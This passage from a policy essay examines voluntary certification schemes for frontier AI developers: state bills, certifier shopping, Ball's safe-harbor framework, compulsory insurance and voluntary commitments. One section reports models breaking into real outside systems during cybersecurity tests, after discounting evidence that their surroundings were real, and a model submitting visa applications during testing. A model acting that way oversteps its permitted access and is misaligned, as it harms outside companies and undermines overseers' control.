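- **Lawsuits.** An audit would count in court if it followed a standard "identified" through the law, but the bill did not explain who identifies a standard or how a judge would know that it applied. Companies might also feel they had to buy a voluntary audit to defend themselves.

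TechNet had already named Ohio's bill and Connecticut's pilot as frameworks that differed from California's. In the July analysis by the California Assembly's privacy committee, TechNet warned that developers could face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". California later dropped its plan to write its own safety standards, which removed part of the problem.

Fathom's 2025 paper responds to this kind of objection by saying that states can learn from each other's experience and recognize each other's results. That would be a good answer if states had done it, but the most concrete step so far is Connecticut's instruction to study reciprocity.

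A better defense is that certification is voluntary. Suppose a Connecticut IVO that focuses on privacy requires Tamarack to delete customers' conversations within a week, while Keel's Ohio standard requires it to keep them for a month to detect slow attacks. Tamarack could not satisfy both by following the stricter rule, as it can with two reporting deadlines. If both requirements were compulsory, it would have to run its service differently in the two states or leave one of them. Under an opt-in scheme, it can give up one certificate and the legal benefit that comes with it, and still legally sell its model in both states.

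BSA's point about lawsuits weakens this defense. California's law bars liability based solely on a failure to follow one of its standards. BSA wanted the law to say also that forgoing an audit cannot establish negligence on its own, but the final text does not. A hospital's lawyer could still argue that a careful developer would have hired an IVO. If juries in several states accepted that argument, developers might feel obliged to get a certificate from each state.

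BSA has an interest here, since it would rather have companies do risk management and impact assessments than face outside audits. It also did not speak for every member, since Xinhua reported that OpenAI supported both of California's auditing laws. International standards are a weak substitute if Hadfield and Clark are right that they consist mostly of procedure. BSA's warning is still fair, because nothing in the current laws would prevent fragmentation.

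### Whether the laws are converging

Under each measure, a state body approves independent assessors, and developers choose whether to use them. Ohio's bill and Connecticut's act set similar requirements for applicants, which must define acceptable risk and propose measurements and targets. Keel could probably adapt one application for both states.

The states agree less on what developers get. California and Connecticut both treat the work as evidence, but Connecticut requires that one of its own approved IVOs did it, while California does not. An audit meant to help a developer in a California court might therefore not help under Connecticut's act. Ohio's proposal would protect developers far more than either state does.

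States have converged on a privately written text before. Ball describes how the American Law Institute, a private body that drafts model statements of the law, endorsed strict liability for defective products in 1964, and most states recognized the change within a few years. A model certification law with a recognition clause could spread the same way, particularly if Fathom promoted identical wording everywhere. So far, legislators have changed the design in each state, and no state has agreed to accept another's certifiers.

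Congress could create a single certification system, but it would then face the choice that Fathom called false. A federal certificate that replaced state certificates and limited state tort suits would preempt state law. If it did neither, developers would have one more certificate to consider, and state courts would still differ. Congress could preempt state law only on the subjects that federal certification covered, but that is essentially Bullock's compromise, and it needs the same votes in Congress that certification was supposed to make unnecessary.

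## Whether letting developers choose their certifier weakens the standard

Developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, whether states or Congress license them, as AI Frontiers points out. Under Ball's framework, Connecticut's pilot and Ohio's bill, certifiers would also propose or write their own criteria. A certifier could therefore win customers by asking less of them, and stricter certifiers would have to relax their criteria or lose business. Critics call this a race to the bottom, and it can happen even if no one lies or takes a bribe.

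### Choosing a certifier and choosing a standard

A certification scheme can give developers, or withhold from them, three choices: whether to seek certification, which certifier to hire and which standard to meet. Critics often treat these as one choice, but American financial audits separate them. A company listed on a stock exchange must have an audit and follow set accounting rules, but it picks its own accounting firm. Shopping around might get it a friendlier auditor, but won't change how the rules define profit.

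Ball lets developers make all three choices, while Hadfield and Clark let them choose only the certifier and, through it, the testing method.

Letting developers choose their certifier does the most damage when certifiers set their own standards. Suppose a certifier called Keel fails any model that writes a working cyberattack more than once in 100 attempts, while a rival called Skiff allows five. A developer whose model does it three times would fail Keel's test but could get a certificate from Skiff, even if both certifiers reported their results accurately. If the government had set the limit at one, Skiff could pass the model only by miscounting or by not trying hard enough to elicit attacks, and a second tester could catch either problem.

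Competition can also reward strictness. A bank might trust Keel's certificate more than Skiff's, and a developer with good safeguards might pay for a test that its weaker rivals would fail. But a safe harbor gives both certificates the same legal value, which favors the cheaper one. The pressure to choose the cheaper certificate is weaker in California and Connecticut, where certification only counts as evidence and an injured person's lawyer can tell the court how little Skiff required.

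### Ball's safeguard

Ball's answer to the race to the bottom is to penalize all of a lax certifier's clients. In his example, Companies A and B both use the most lenient certifier, and one of B's models causes a major harm after poor oversight. The commission can then revoke the certifier's license, and A loses its safe harbor along with B. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and expects the commission to use it only for serious misconduct.

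An example with invented numbers shows when it would work. Tamarack and a rival developer, Alder, each choose between the two certifiers. Keel costs a client $15 million a year, including the extra safeguards it requires, and Skiff costs $5 million. Each Skiff client has a 10 percent chance a year of causing a major harm. If the commission revokes Skiff's license, each client faces $50 million in expected liability from a year without protection and loses another $30 million to a rushed audit and lost contracts. The example assumes that Keel is careful enough never to lose its license.

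A developer saves money by using Skiff if

*S > q × [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ] × V*

where *S* is the saving from using Skiff ($10 million), *h* is each client's chance of causing a major harm, *n* is the number of Skiff's clients, *q* is the chance that the commission revokes the license after a harm, and *V* is what a client loses if it does ($80 million).

| Skiff's clients | Chance that at least one causes a major harm | Expected loss per client if the commission always revokes | Expected loss per client if it revokes half the time |
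|---|---|---|---|
| Tamarack only | 10% | $8 million | $4 million |
| Tamarack and Alder | 19% | $15.2 million | $7.6 million |

If the commission always revokes, Skiff is a good deal only if one developer uses it, so the other would stay with Keel. Ball's safeguard then keeps both developers from choosing the lenient certifier, as he intends, but Skiff stays in business. If the commission revokes less than about two-thirds of the time, both developers save money by using Skiff.

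The safeguard is much weaker against rare disasters. If each client's chance of causing a major harm is 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the expected loss with both developers at Skiff falls to $1.6 million, even if revocation is certain, and Skiff wins easily. The threat of revocation after a harm is therefore weakest against catastrophes, the rare events that frontier AI laws mainly address.

The commission's periodic reviews could catch Skiff before any harm occurs, and frequent, expert reviews would make Skiff riskier for developers to choose. But Skiff might enforce its weak standard perfectly. The commission would then have to show that the standard itself was negligent, which is hard without rules that define a good standard.

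Shared punishment also gives clients mixed motives. Tamarack would want Skiff to police Alder closely, but Tamarack could lose its own protection if it reported a serious problem at Alder.

#### Whether a commission would use it

The more developers a certifier has, the harder it is to punish. If four of the five leading developers used Skiff, revoking its license over the conduct of one developer would expose all four to lawsuits. The other three could fairly object, and they would have many lobbyists to press their case. Developers could foresee this, so joining the most popular certifier might be the safest choice even if everyone knew that certifier was lax.

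Accounting has had this problem. The firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron, leaving four firms able to audit most of the largest companies. In 2005 one of the four, KPMG, admitted to criminal wrongdoing over tax shelters. The Justice Department settled for $456 million and outside monitoring instead of taking the firm to trial, where a conviction could have left large companies with three auditors.

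A commission could use smaller penalties, such as fining the certifier, barring it from taking new clients or giving existing clients a few months to move. These penalties are more credible threats because they do less harm to innocent companies, but that also gives developers less reason to avoid Skiff. Capping the share of frontier developers that any one certifier may serve would help more, if there were enough qualified certifiers to take the rest.

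Financial penalties may also not deter these companies. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that people who expect their next model to transform the world may not care much about a lawsuit that drags on for years afterwards. Leicht probably underestimates how much their investors and lawyers care, but his argument is a reason not to rely on the threat of penalties alone.

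### Evidence from credit ratings

Leicht compares AI certifiers to the credit rating agencies, which gave good ratings to very risky mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that assembled these investments chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and a bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could go to another. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities that it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

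The downgrades alone don't prove that the payment system was to blame, because the agencies' models also failed to anticipate a nationwide fall in house prices. Better evidence comes from the 1970s, when the agencies switched from charging investors to charging the companies that issue bonds, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were still paying it. After it began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

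Competition also seems to have made ratings worse. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, which took more business in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted company defaults less accurately.

Competition raised standards in the market for rating insurance companies. When Standard & Poor's entered the market, which A.M. Best had dominated, it demanded more than A.M. Best did for a similar rating, and strong insurers sought the tougher rating to stand out. People who buy insurance lose money if their insurer fails, so they want accurate ratings. People harmed by a stranger's misuse of an AI system don't have a buyer's influence over which certifier the developer picks.

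The comparison with mortgage ratings fits frontier AI fairly well. Both markets have few raters and a few very large customers. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated investments, so a good rating was valuable even if nobody believed it. A safe harbor would make AI certification valuable in the same way. An AI certifier could be under more pressure than Moody's was, since losing one of five developers might cost it a fifth of its income. A bad certification would also take longer to expose than a bad rating. Mortgage defaults reveal a bad rating within a few years, whereas a capable attacker might never try to use a model with poor safeguards against biological weapons.

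### Evidence from environmental audits in Gujarat

The most direct test of whether it matters who picks and pays the auditor is a two-year randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting factories to hire a private environmental auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories. About half kept the usual system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

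- The experiment assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and nothing from the factory.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the usual system reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59 percent did. Many auditors had reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

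This is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them and that companies respond to honest audits. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, so a legislature that copied only the random assignment might get a smaller effect.

The Gujarat experiment is hard to apply to AI mainly because its repeat measurements depended on there being a correct answer. Two technicians with working equipment should get about the same reading from a chimney, but two skilled teams can attack the same model for a month and find different weaknesses without either being at fault. Gujarat's government had also already set the pollution limit, so the experiment shows how to stop certifiers from cheating on a standard but provides little evidence about certifiers that compete by writing easier ones.

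An auditor had little reason to please any one factory because there were hundreds of them, but there are few developers. If three certifiers took turns examining five developers, each would soon examine the same developer again and might want good relations with it. Taking the choice away from the developer would still help, because Tamarack could no longer punish Keel by hiring Skiff.

### Compulsory insurance as an alternative

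The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argued in a 2026 essay for AI Frontiers that legislators should require developers to carry liability insurance instead. A certifier keeps its fee even if it passes a dangerous model, whereas an insurer has to pay when a model it covers injures someone. Developers could still shop for the cheapest policy, but an insurer that won their business by ignoring risks would lose money on the claims.

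Insurers have sometimes made people safer. In 1752, Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurance company in Philadelphia, where wooden houses often burned down at the time. The company encouraged building in brick and helped spread fire prevention, according to Trout, Dattani and Kvist in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. The Institute for Law & AI adds in another post that an insurer covering a whole neighborhood gains more from fire safety than any single homeowner, who ignores the danger to the neighbors. An insurer covering several AI developers could similarly benefit from safety research that none of them would fund alone.

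Insurance would probably fail without liability, as Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's working group on frontier AI. A legislature would therefore have to choose between compulsory insurance and a full safe harbor, or limit the safe harbor to part of the damage.

#### Catastrophes too large to insure

Suppose Tamarack buys a policy that pays at most $1 billion per event. The company faces the same risks as in the earlier example, including a 1 in 100 chance of a $2 billion cyberattack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe.

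| Event | Average harm per year | Average cost to the insurer per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misuse | $20 million | $20 million |
| Major cyberattack | $20 million | $10 million |
| Catastrophe | $100 million | $1 million |

The catastrophe accounts for 71 percent of the average harm but only 3 percent of the insurer's costs. A safeguard that halved the chance of a catastrophe for $5 million a year would be well worth its cost to society, since it would prevent $50 million of harm. But it would save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not insist on it.

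There are two proposals for covering the rest:

- **A public insurance program.** Trout (2024) would make developers above a certain level of computing power pay the government a fee for each training run, with independent experts modeling the risk. The fee would depend on effective computing power. That makes it easy to collect, but a developer could not lower such a fee by adding safeguards.
- **Catastrophe bonds.** Under the plan in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, investors would put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer and stand to lose their money in a defined disaster. Regulators could make a minimum amount compulsory. This would bring in more capital than insurers have to spare for AI, but the bonds would also have an upper limit.

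#### Too little data

Insurers have to estimate a risk before they can charge for it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safety measures customers describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to improve it. Some insurers are trying to leave the AI market. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

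AIG's experience gives reason to doubt that having capital at stake makes insurers judge risk well. Before 2008, AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage investments. It collected fees for years, then needed a government rescue that reached $182 billion. An insurer that underprices a rare disaster looks profitable until the disaster happens, so competition among insurers can also become a race to the bottom.

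Insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes, and insurers would need the kind of testing that certifiers offer. Legislators could combine the two by requiring insurance and letting the insurer choose the certifier. Skiff would then have to satisfy a company that pays for its mistakes, up to the policy limit.

### Remedies within a certification scheme

#### Divestment and staffing rules

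Ball's divestment and staffing rules would apply to certifiers' staff and boards. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that developers not own or govern the organizations that evaluate them. It would also bar evaluators from doing other significant business with the developer and from receiving any reward that depends on their findings.

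Such rules leave gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes the forum's detailed standard for overlooking recent jobs at a developer, past consulting work and pending job offers. The standard also lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), traces the people and foundations that recur across the forum's twelve members. Shared donors don't prove that an evaluation is wrong, and because experts are scarce, a rule against every such tie might leave nobody to do the work.

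Stricter rules could close most of these gaps, but not the most important one here. Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator may go easy on a company because it wants access again. Even evaluators who own no shares and have never worked in the industry have that motive.

#### California's auditor registry

The law behind California's registry of compliance auditors is AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 813. It is the most detailed attempt so far to write independence rules for AI auditors into law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes these rules:

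- An auditor must turn down work if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It cannot audit anything it materially helped to design or run.
- Nobody can seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit.
- Nobody can work on the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for its subject.

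Auditors must also tell the company what they couldn't examine and keep their evidence for at least 10 years. Employees can report misconduct without retaliation. The state can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead.

The law deals well with auditors who check their own work and gives outsiders somewhere to complain, but it is weaker on what happens after the audit. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can ask the company for a job days after signing a favorable report. The law also lets companies choose and pay their auditors.

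AB 1405 may not cover much of what certifiers do, because a test of whether a model exceeds legal requirements isn't an audit of compliance with state law. SB 813's own criteria for IVOs, in the text on GovBuddy, allow an IVO to take payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out a bonus for passing Tamarack, but Skiff could still lose next year's contract by failing it.

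#### Assigned certifiers and pooled fees

The Gujarat experiment supports taking both the choice of certifier and the payment away from developers. In the last phase of ARI's plan, government would assign one of each developer's two IVOs. According to the California Assembly's privacy committee, Anthropic, which would be among the companies examined, proposed in June 2026 that government pay evaluators or set up a common pool for their fees. Evaluators would then not depend on any one developer.

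A pool would depend on few contributors. If five developers paid equal shares and one left, the pool would lose a fifth of its income. Assignment also weakens one of Ball's reasons for having several certifiers, that competition for clients would keep costs down. Certifiers could instead compete for contracts from the commission, which would judge both price and quality. Both remedies work best in a compulsory scheme, because a developer that dislikes its assigned certifier can otherwise drop out.

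#### Minimum criteria set by government

A minimum standard would limit how far certifiers could lower their requirements to attract developers. If the commission required that a model write a working attack in no more than one of 100 attempts, certifiers could set a stricter limit but not a looser one. Many would probably settle at the minimum, so the commission would have to keep raising it as models and attacks improved.

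The May 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have had the attorney general set minimum requirements for certifiers' plans, CalMatters reports. The final law instead has each certifier propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the state considers when deciding whether to approve it. In Congress, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had auditors judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Auditors with that much discretion have more room to be lenient than those who check a developer against a fixed rule.

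Official criteria can also be too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on AI hiring tools, which requires audits but seems to have covered too little to change how employers behave. A strict, independent auditor would not have solved that problem.

The commission could check the certifiers' results instead of writing every test itself. It could plant weaknesses in a model, give that model to both Keel and Skiff, and count how many weaknesses each found. American regulators already require many medical laboratories to analyze samples whose contents the sender knows. Testing certifiers with planted weaknesses would provide some of the check that repeat measurements provided in Gujarat. A certifier that missed most of them would struggle to argue that it had merely chosen a different standard.

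## Whether voluntary participation leaves the gravest risks unregulated

Assigned certifiers, pooled fees and planted weaknesses improve oversight only for developers that have agreed to it. Ball's framework and the state measures all let a developer stay out. Critics think this matters most for the worst dangers, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer may decline certification without breaking any law.
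2. The developers that decline may be the ones with the most dangerous models.
3. If a certified developer misbehaves, the certifier's main sanction is to withdraw the certificate. That takes away a benefit but doesn't prohibit anything.
4. Nobody in the scheme can therefore stop a reckless release.
5. Lawsuits come only after the harm, and a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns.

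Ball's design lets developers decline to participate, and neither the certifiers nor the commission can order anyone to hold back a model. The claims about which developers would stay out and what lawsuits can deter need more support.

### Who would stay out

A developer with weak safeguards would have to spend more than a careful rival to pass a certifier's tests, but it also expects more lawsuits, so a safe harbor is worth more to it. For frequent, moderate misuse such as fraud, that protection could well justify the expense, and the scheme would then attract some of the developers that most need oversight. They are less likely to join for protection against liability for catastrophes, because a company gains little from being shielded from damages it could never pay.

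In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht gives another reason to expect the wrong companies to stay out. He calls Ball's proposal strong and shares his preference for a market-led AI industry, but asks why a developer that believes it is about to release a world-changing system would not opt out. The threat of a later lawsuit may mean little to such a company. Leicht concedes that these are edge cases, but he thinks they include many of the plausible ways for AI to go badly wrong.

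Ball's framework lets certified developers leave, which makes this problem worse. Tamarack could stay certified through three years of ordinary releases, then leave a month before releasing a model that Keel would have refused to approve. It would give up its safe harbor, but by then it would no longer care about lawsuits. A legislature could require developers to give six months' notice before leaving, during which the certifier would keep its access and report its findings to the commission. This wouldn't stop the release, but it would at least warn officials.

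### Harms larger than a company can pay for

Ball accepts the point about insolvency. Replying to readers on Hyperdimensional, he writes that catastrophic harms would be "existential financial threats" for most developers other than the largest technology companies, and that firms in other industries tend to ignore risks that large. His example is the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which he says sees little point in planning for a Chinese invasion because it would be so thoroughly ruined by one.

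Like the insurer in the earlier example, developers would save little by helping to prevent a $100 billion catastrophe. Even if courts always held the developer liable, a safeguard that halved the chance of that catastrophe would save a company worth $10 billion only $5 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm prevented. Only a company that could pay the full $100 billion would have a financial reason to spend as much on the safeguard as it is worth to the public.

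Damages also stop adding to the deterrent once they exceed a company's assets. A $10 billion company loses everything in a $10 billion disaster and can lose no more in a $100 billion one. One reader asked Ball what would make a certifier care ten times as much about risks ten times as large. Ball answered that revoking a license has such serious downsides for a state that only a very bad harm would justify it, which gives certifiers a reason to worry especially about major harms. That explains why a certifier would fear a disaster more than a minor fraud, but not why it would fear an enormous disaster more than a large one, since it can lose its license only once.

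Ball uses insolvency as an argument against relying on tort law. If the threat of damages does little to prevent catastrophes, the public gives up little deterrence by offering a safe harbor. This is a fair point about disasters that would bankrupt the developer, but preventing them would then depend almost entirely on the certifier's standards. Another reader objected that nobody can yet give meaningful assurance about advanced AI systems, and that liability is one of the best protections against dangers no one has thought to test for. Neither the standards nor the threat of lawsuits would protect the public from an unforeseen harm too large for the developer to pay for.

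Some changes to the scheme would help a little:

- **Late liability.** Ball suggests that a developer could become liable retroactively for a harm bad enough to cost it its certificate. The developer could still be unable to pay.
- **A bond.** Certifiers could deposit money that they forfeit if they negligently approve a dangerous developer. This gives them more to lose than future fees and could help to pay victims, but only up to the size of the bond.
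- **Personal bans.** A reader who works in mortgage finance noted that many bad actors from before the 2008 crisis went straight back into the industry. He wanted to stop the founders of a negligent AI company from starting another. A ban would still hurt founders whose company had gone bankrupt, though someone who expects to transform the world may not fear it.

### Enforcement after the harm

Leicht also wrote the essay in The Dispatch that compares certifiers to credit rating agencies, so the two pieces should count as one critic's view. His main complaint there is that accountability comes too late. Investigators examined the rating agencies' failures closely, but only after the financial crisis. Under private governance, he argues, nobody stops a company at any point during reckless development and release, and its victims gain only the right to sue. Certifiers are not part of the executive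 branch and have no legal basis for intervening.

Leicht's criticism understates what certifiers can do before harm occurs. Keel withheld Tamarack's certificate until the company had fixed its monitoring, months before a customer attacked the hospital. A certifier can prevent harm when the developer wants the certificate badly enough. The criticism does hold for a developer willing to do without one, and nothing in the scheme stops that developer from going ahead.

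Leicht would therefore have government keep the ability to step in before a release. Officials would need to examine ordinary commercial models to recognize the rare dangerous one, so they would repeat much of the certifiers' work. He could accept that duplication, but he worries more that legislators would stop funding government expertise once private bodies seemed to be handling the urgent questions. No state has run a certification scheme long enough to test this prediction. ARI's plan keeps government examiners at work in every phase, which is one way to guard against that loss of funding.

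#### Development in secret

Leicht's other concern is that governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security. He describes two ways in which this could undermine private governance:

- Government might exempt developers that work closely with it, on the grounds that a private certifier cannot protect their secrets. The most advanced work would then happen outside the scheme, while other developers continued to bear its costs.
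- Government might instead make certifiers meet strict security rules. Leicht prefers this, but expensive rules would keep new certifiers out and let officials decide in practice which ones could exist.

He thinks private governance is especially vulnerable to exemptions, because it is easier to argue against trusting a private firm with secrets than against trusting a government agency. A 2026 federal order shows how a separate channel might start. It lets developers give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Participation is voluntary, and the agencies can't block a launch. The order doesn't exempt anyone from certification, but a developer could plausibly tell a state commission that the federal government had already examined its model.

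Brundage's exchange with Ball was much more tentative than these criticisms, though it is sometimes grouped with them. *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal* presents Brundage's comments alongside some of Ball's replies. Brundage found a lot to like in the plan. He wrote that the dialogue reached no conclusion and that he wasn't sure he endorsed everything he had said in it.

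### What defenders can reply

The most natural reply is to compare a voluntary scheme with the law that would exist without it. California and New York do not require developers to get permission before a release, so a reckless company could go ahead in either state whether or not a certification scheme existed. Ball describes the aim of governance as "a modicum of order" rather than absolute control, and warns that the technology is otherwise spreading with few rules made for it. If four of five developers join, those four have outside oversight they might not have had.

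That is a good answer to anyone who compares private governance with an ideal regulator. It is less convincing when a legislature could realistically pass something stronger, and some governments now require outside audits. The comparison also has to include what the public gives up in exchange for certification. Injured people lose very little if certification earns only a provision about evidence, but a full safe harbor may deprive them of compensation.

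Defenders can also point out that frontier developers are few and all care about their reputations. Ball expects the leading companies' practices to become a benchmark for the rest. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports some evidence of restraint: in September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman said the next day that pacing the company's progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. The halt was costly, but it rested on OpenAI's own judgment. Critics worry about a company that judges differently, and with so few developers, one such company could matter a great deal.

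Finally, developers that stay out remain exposed to tort claims. A court might compare their conduct with that of certified rivals, which would make carelessness easier to prove. But this reply is hard to reconcile with Ball's case for the safe harbor. He told Leicht that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht answered that the plan would keep liability that way permanently, because legislators who fixed tort law would remove the reason to join. If courts are as unpredictable as Ball believes, they are a poor safeguard against developers that decline to join, but if they work well enough to restrain those developers, the others have less need of a safe harbor.

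### Three test cases

#### A developer that declines

Bracken, an invented rival of Tamarack, never applies for certification. Its engineers find that Bracken's newest model can guide a novice through most steps of making a dangerous virus, and that the model's safeguards fail under persistent questioning. Bracken releases the model anyway because a competitor is about to launch.

Under Ball's scheme, no certifier has examined Bracken, and the commission has no power over it and might not know about the test results. If Bracken is large enough for SB 53 to apply, California can fine it for breaking the company's own safety framework, but only up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of that size.

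If a customer then uses the model to start an outbreak, the victims can sue Bracken for negligence, and its own test results would be powerful evidence. They would collect only what Bracken and its insurers could pay. Ball rejects the idea that the law need only pursue the person who misused the model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast, he mocked the idea of suing Al-Qaeda over a pandemic and said that AI companies still have a responsibility to reduce well-known dangers. His scheme gives Bracken a financial reason to accept that responsibility but does not require it to.

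#### An open-weight model without its safeguards

Suppose another developer, Sorrel, publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A certifier for open-weight models has approved the company. Within a week, a stranger retrains the model so that it no longer refuses requests and posts the altered copy online. Someone else uses that copy to attack a water company.

Sorrel's safe harbor would normally cover this, because other people removed the safeguards and misused the model. The water company would have to sue the attacker or the stranger, if it could find either. It could also argue that Sorrel was reckless to publish a model whose safeguards were so easy to remove. But safeguards on open-weight models are generally easy to remove, so a court that accepted the argument would leave the developers of these models with almost no safe harbor. A legislature would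 do better to settle the question in the statute.

Withdrawing Sorrel's certificate would not recall the copies. A certifier therefore has to assess the model before publication, for example by removing the safeguards and testing what the model can do without them. It could refuse to certify Sorrel if the result was too dangerous. Sorrel could still publish, but it would then face something close to strict liability if Ball is right about how courts would treat open models. That risk gives American developers of open-weight models an unusually strong reason to join. A foreign developer with few assets in the United States has much less reason to, since American plaintiffs would struggle to collect from it.

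In a footnote to his framework, Ball writes that "the resolution to this problem is unclear". In 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risks, but that this could change with the next generation. He describes the decision as technical and political, and says a governance regime would have to make it. His own scheme leaves it to certifiers and developers, who cannot stop someone who disagrees from releasing a model irreversibly.

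#### A model that breaks into other companies' systems during a test

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the tests as simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests.

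Ball's scheme leaves the developer liable here, certified or not, because the safe harbor covers only misuse by other people. His certifiers would oversee the whole company, so a good one would check whether a test environment was really cut off from the internet. A certifier that examined only finished products could miss the problem.

Other versions of private governance could treat the case differently. Ohio's bill isn't limited to customer misuse, so if an IVO had already verified the model against cyberattacks, the developer might get a strong presumption against liability. A legislature would also have to decide how to treat a breakout that occurs while an outside evaluator is running the test, because the evaluator is neither the developer nor someone misusing the model in any ordinary sense.

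Liability may do little in such cases because the damage can be small. A company whose systems a model enters briefly might spend $50,000 on an investigation and decide not to sue, although the same failure could be disastrous in a more capable model. Some harms have no obvious plaintiff. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. That incident prompted the federal AI task force's first action, and within days the task force was telling developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A duty to report near misses would catch problems that tort law does not address, and certifiers could impose one on the developers that join.

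### How well companies have kept voluntary promises

No developer has yet spent a year under an opt-in certification scheme, so the best evidence comes from simpler voluntary commitments. In 2023, the Biden administration secured eight of these from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in July 2024. They included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft.

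In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company earned a point for each indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met it.

| Measure | Score |
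|---|---|
| Average company | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights. Critics of voluntary schemes can cite this as a worrying result, since anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can remove its safeguards. But Wang and colleagues note that a company may have good reasons to keep its security practices private, and that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A zero therefore means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the company may still have protected its weights well. Some of the companies also barely develop models of their own.

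The largest developers did better, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon taking the top six places and each scoring at least 60 percent. This gives some support to the view that prominent companies care about their reputations. But the scores can't show whether the companies changed anything because of the commitments, since some would have tested their models anyway. The White House created no system for checking compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business and let the public verify what companies have done.

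#### The 2026 accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They agreed to four voluntary steps, including strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

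The industry had a large part in writing the Trump AI accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the one-page text and circulated the draft, which contained no penalties or timeline. A company's record on one set of promises is evidently a poor guide to whether it will join the next. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments and scored fairly well on them, but neither signed the accord, although Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it. xAI was not among the 16 companies in 2023, but its owner signed this time.

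In December the signatories agreed to dates, which Stan lists:

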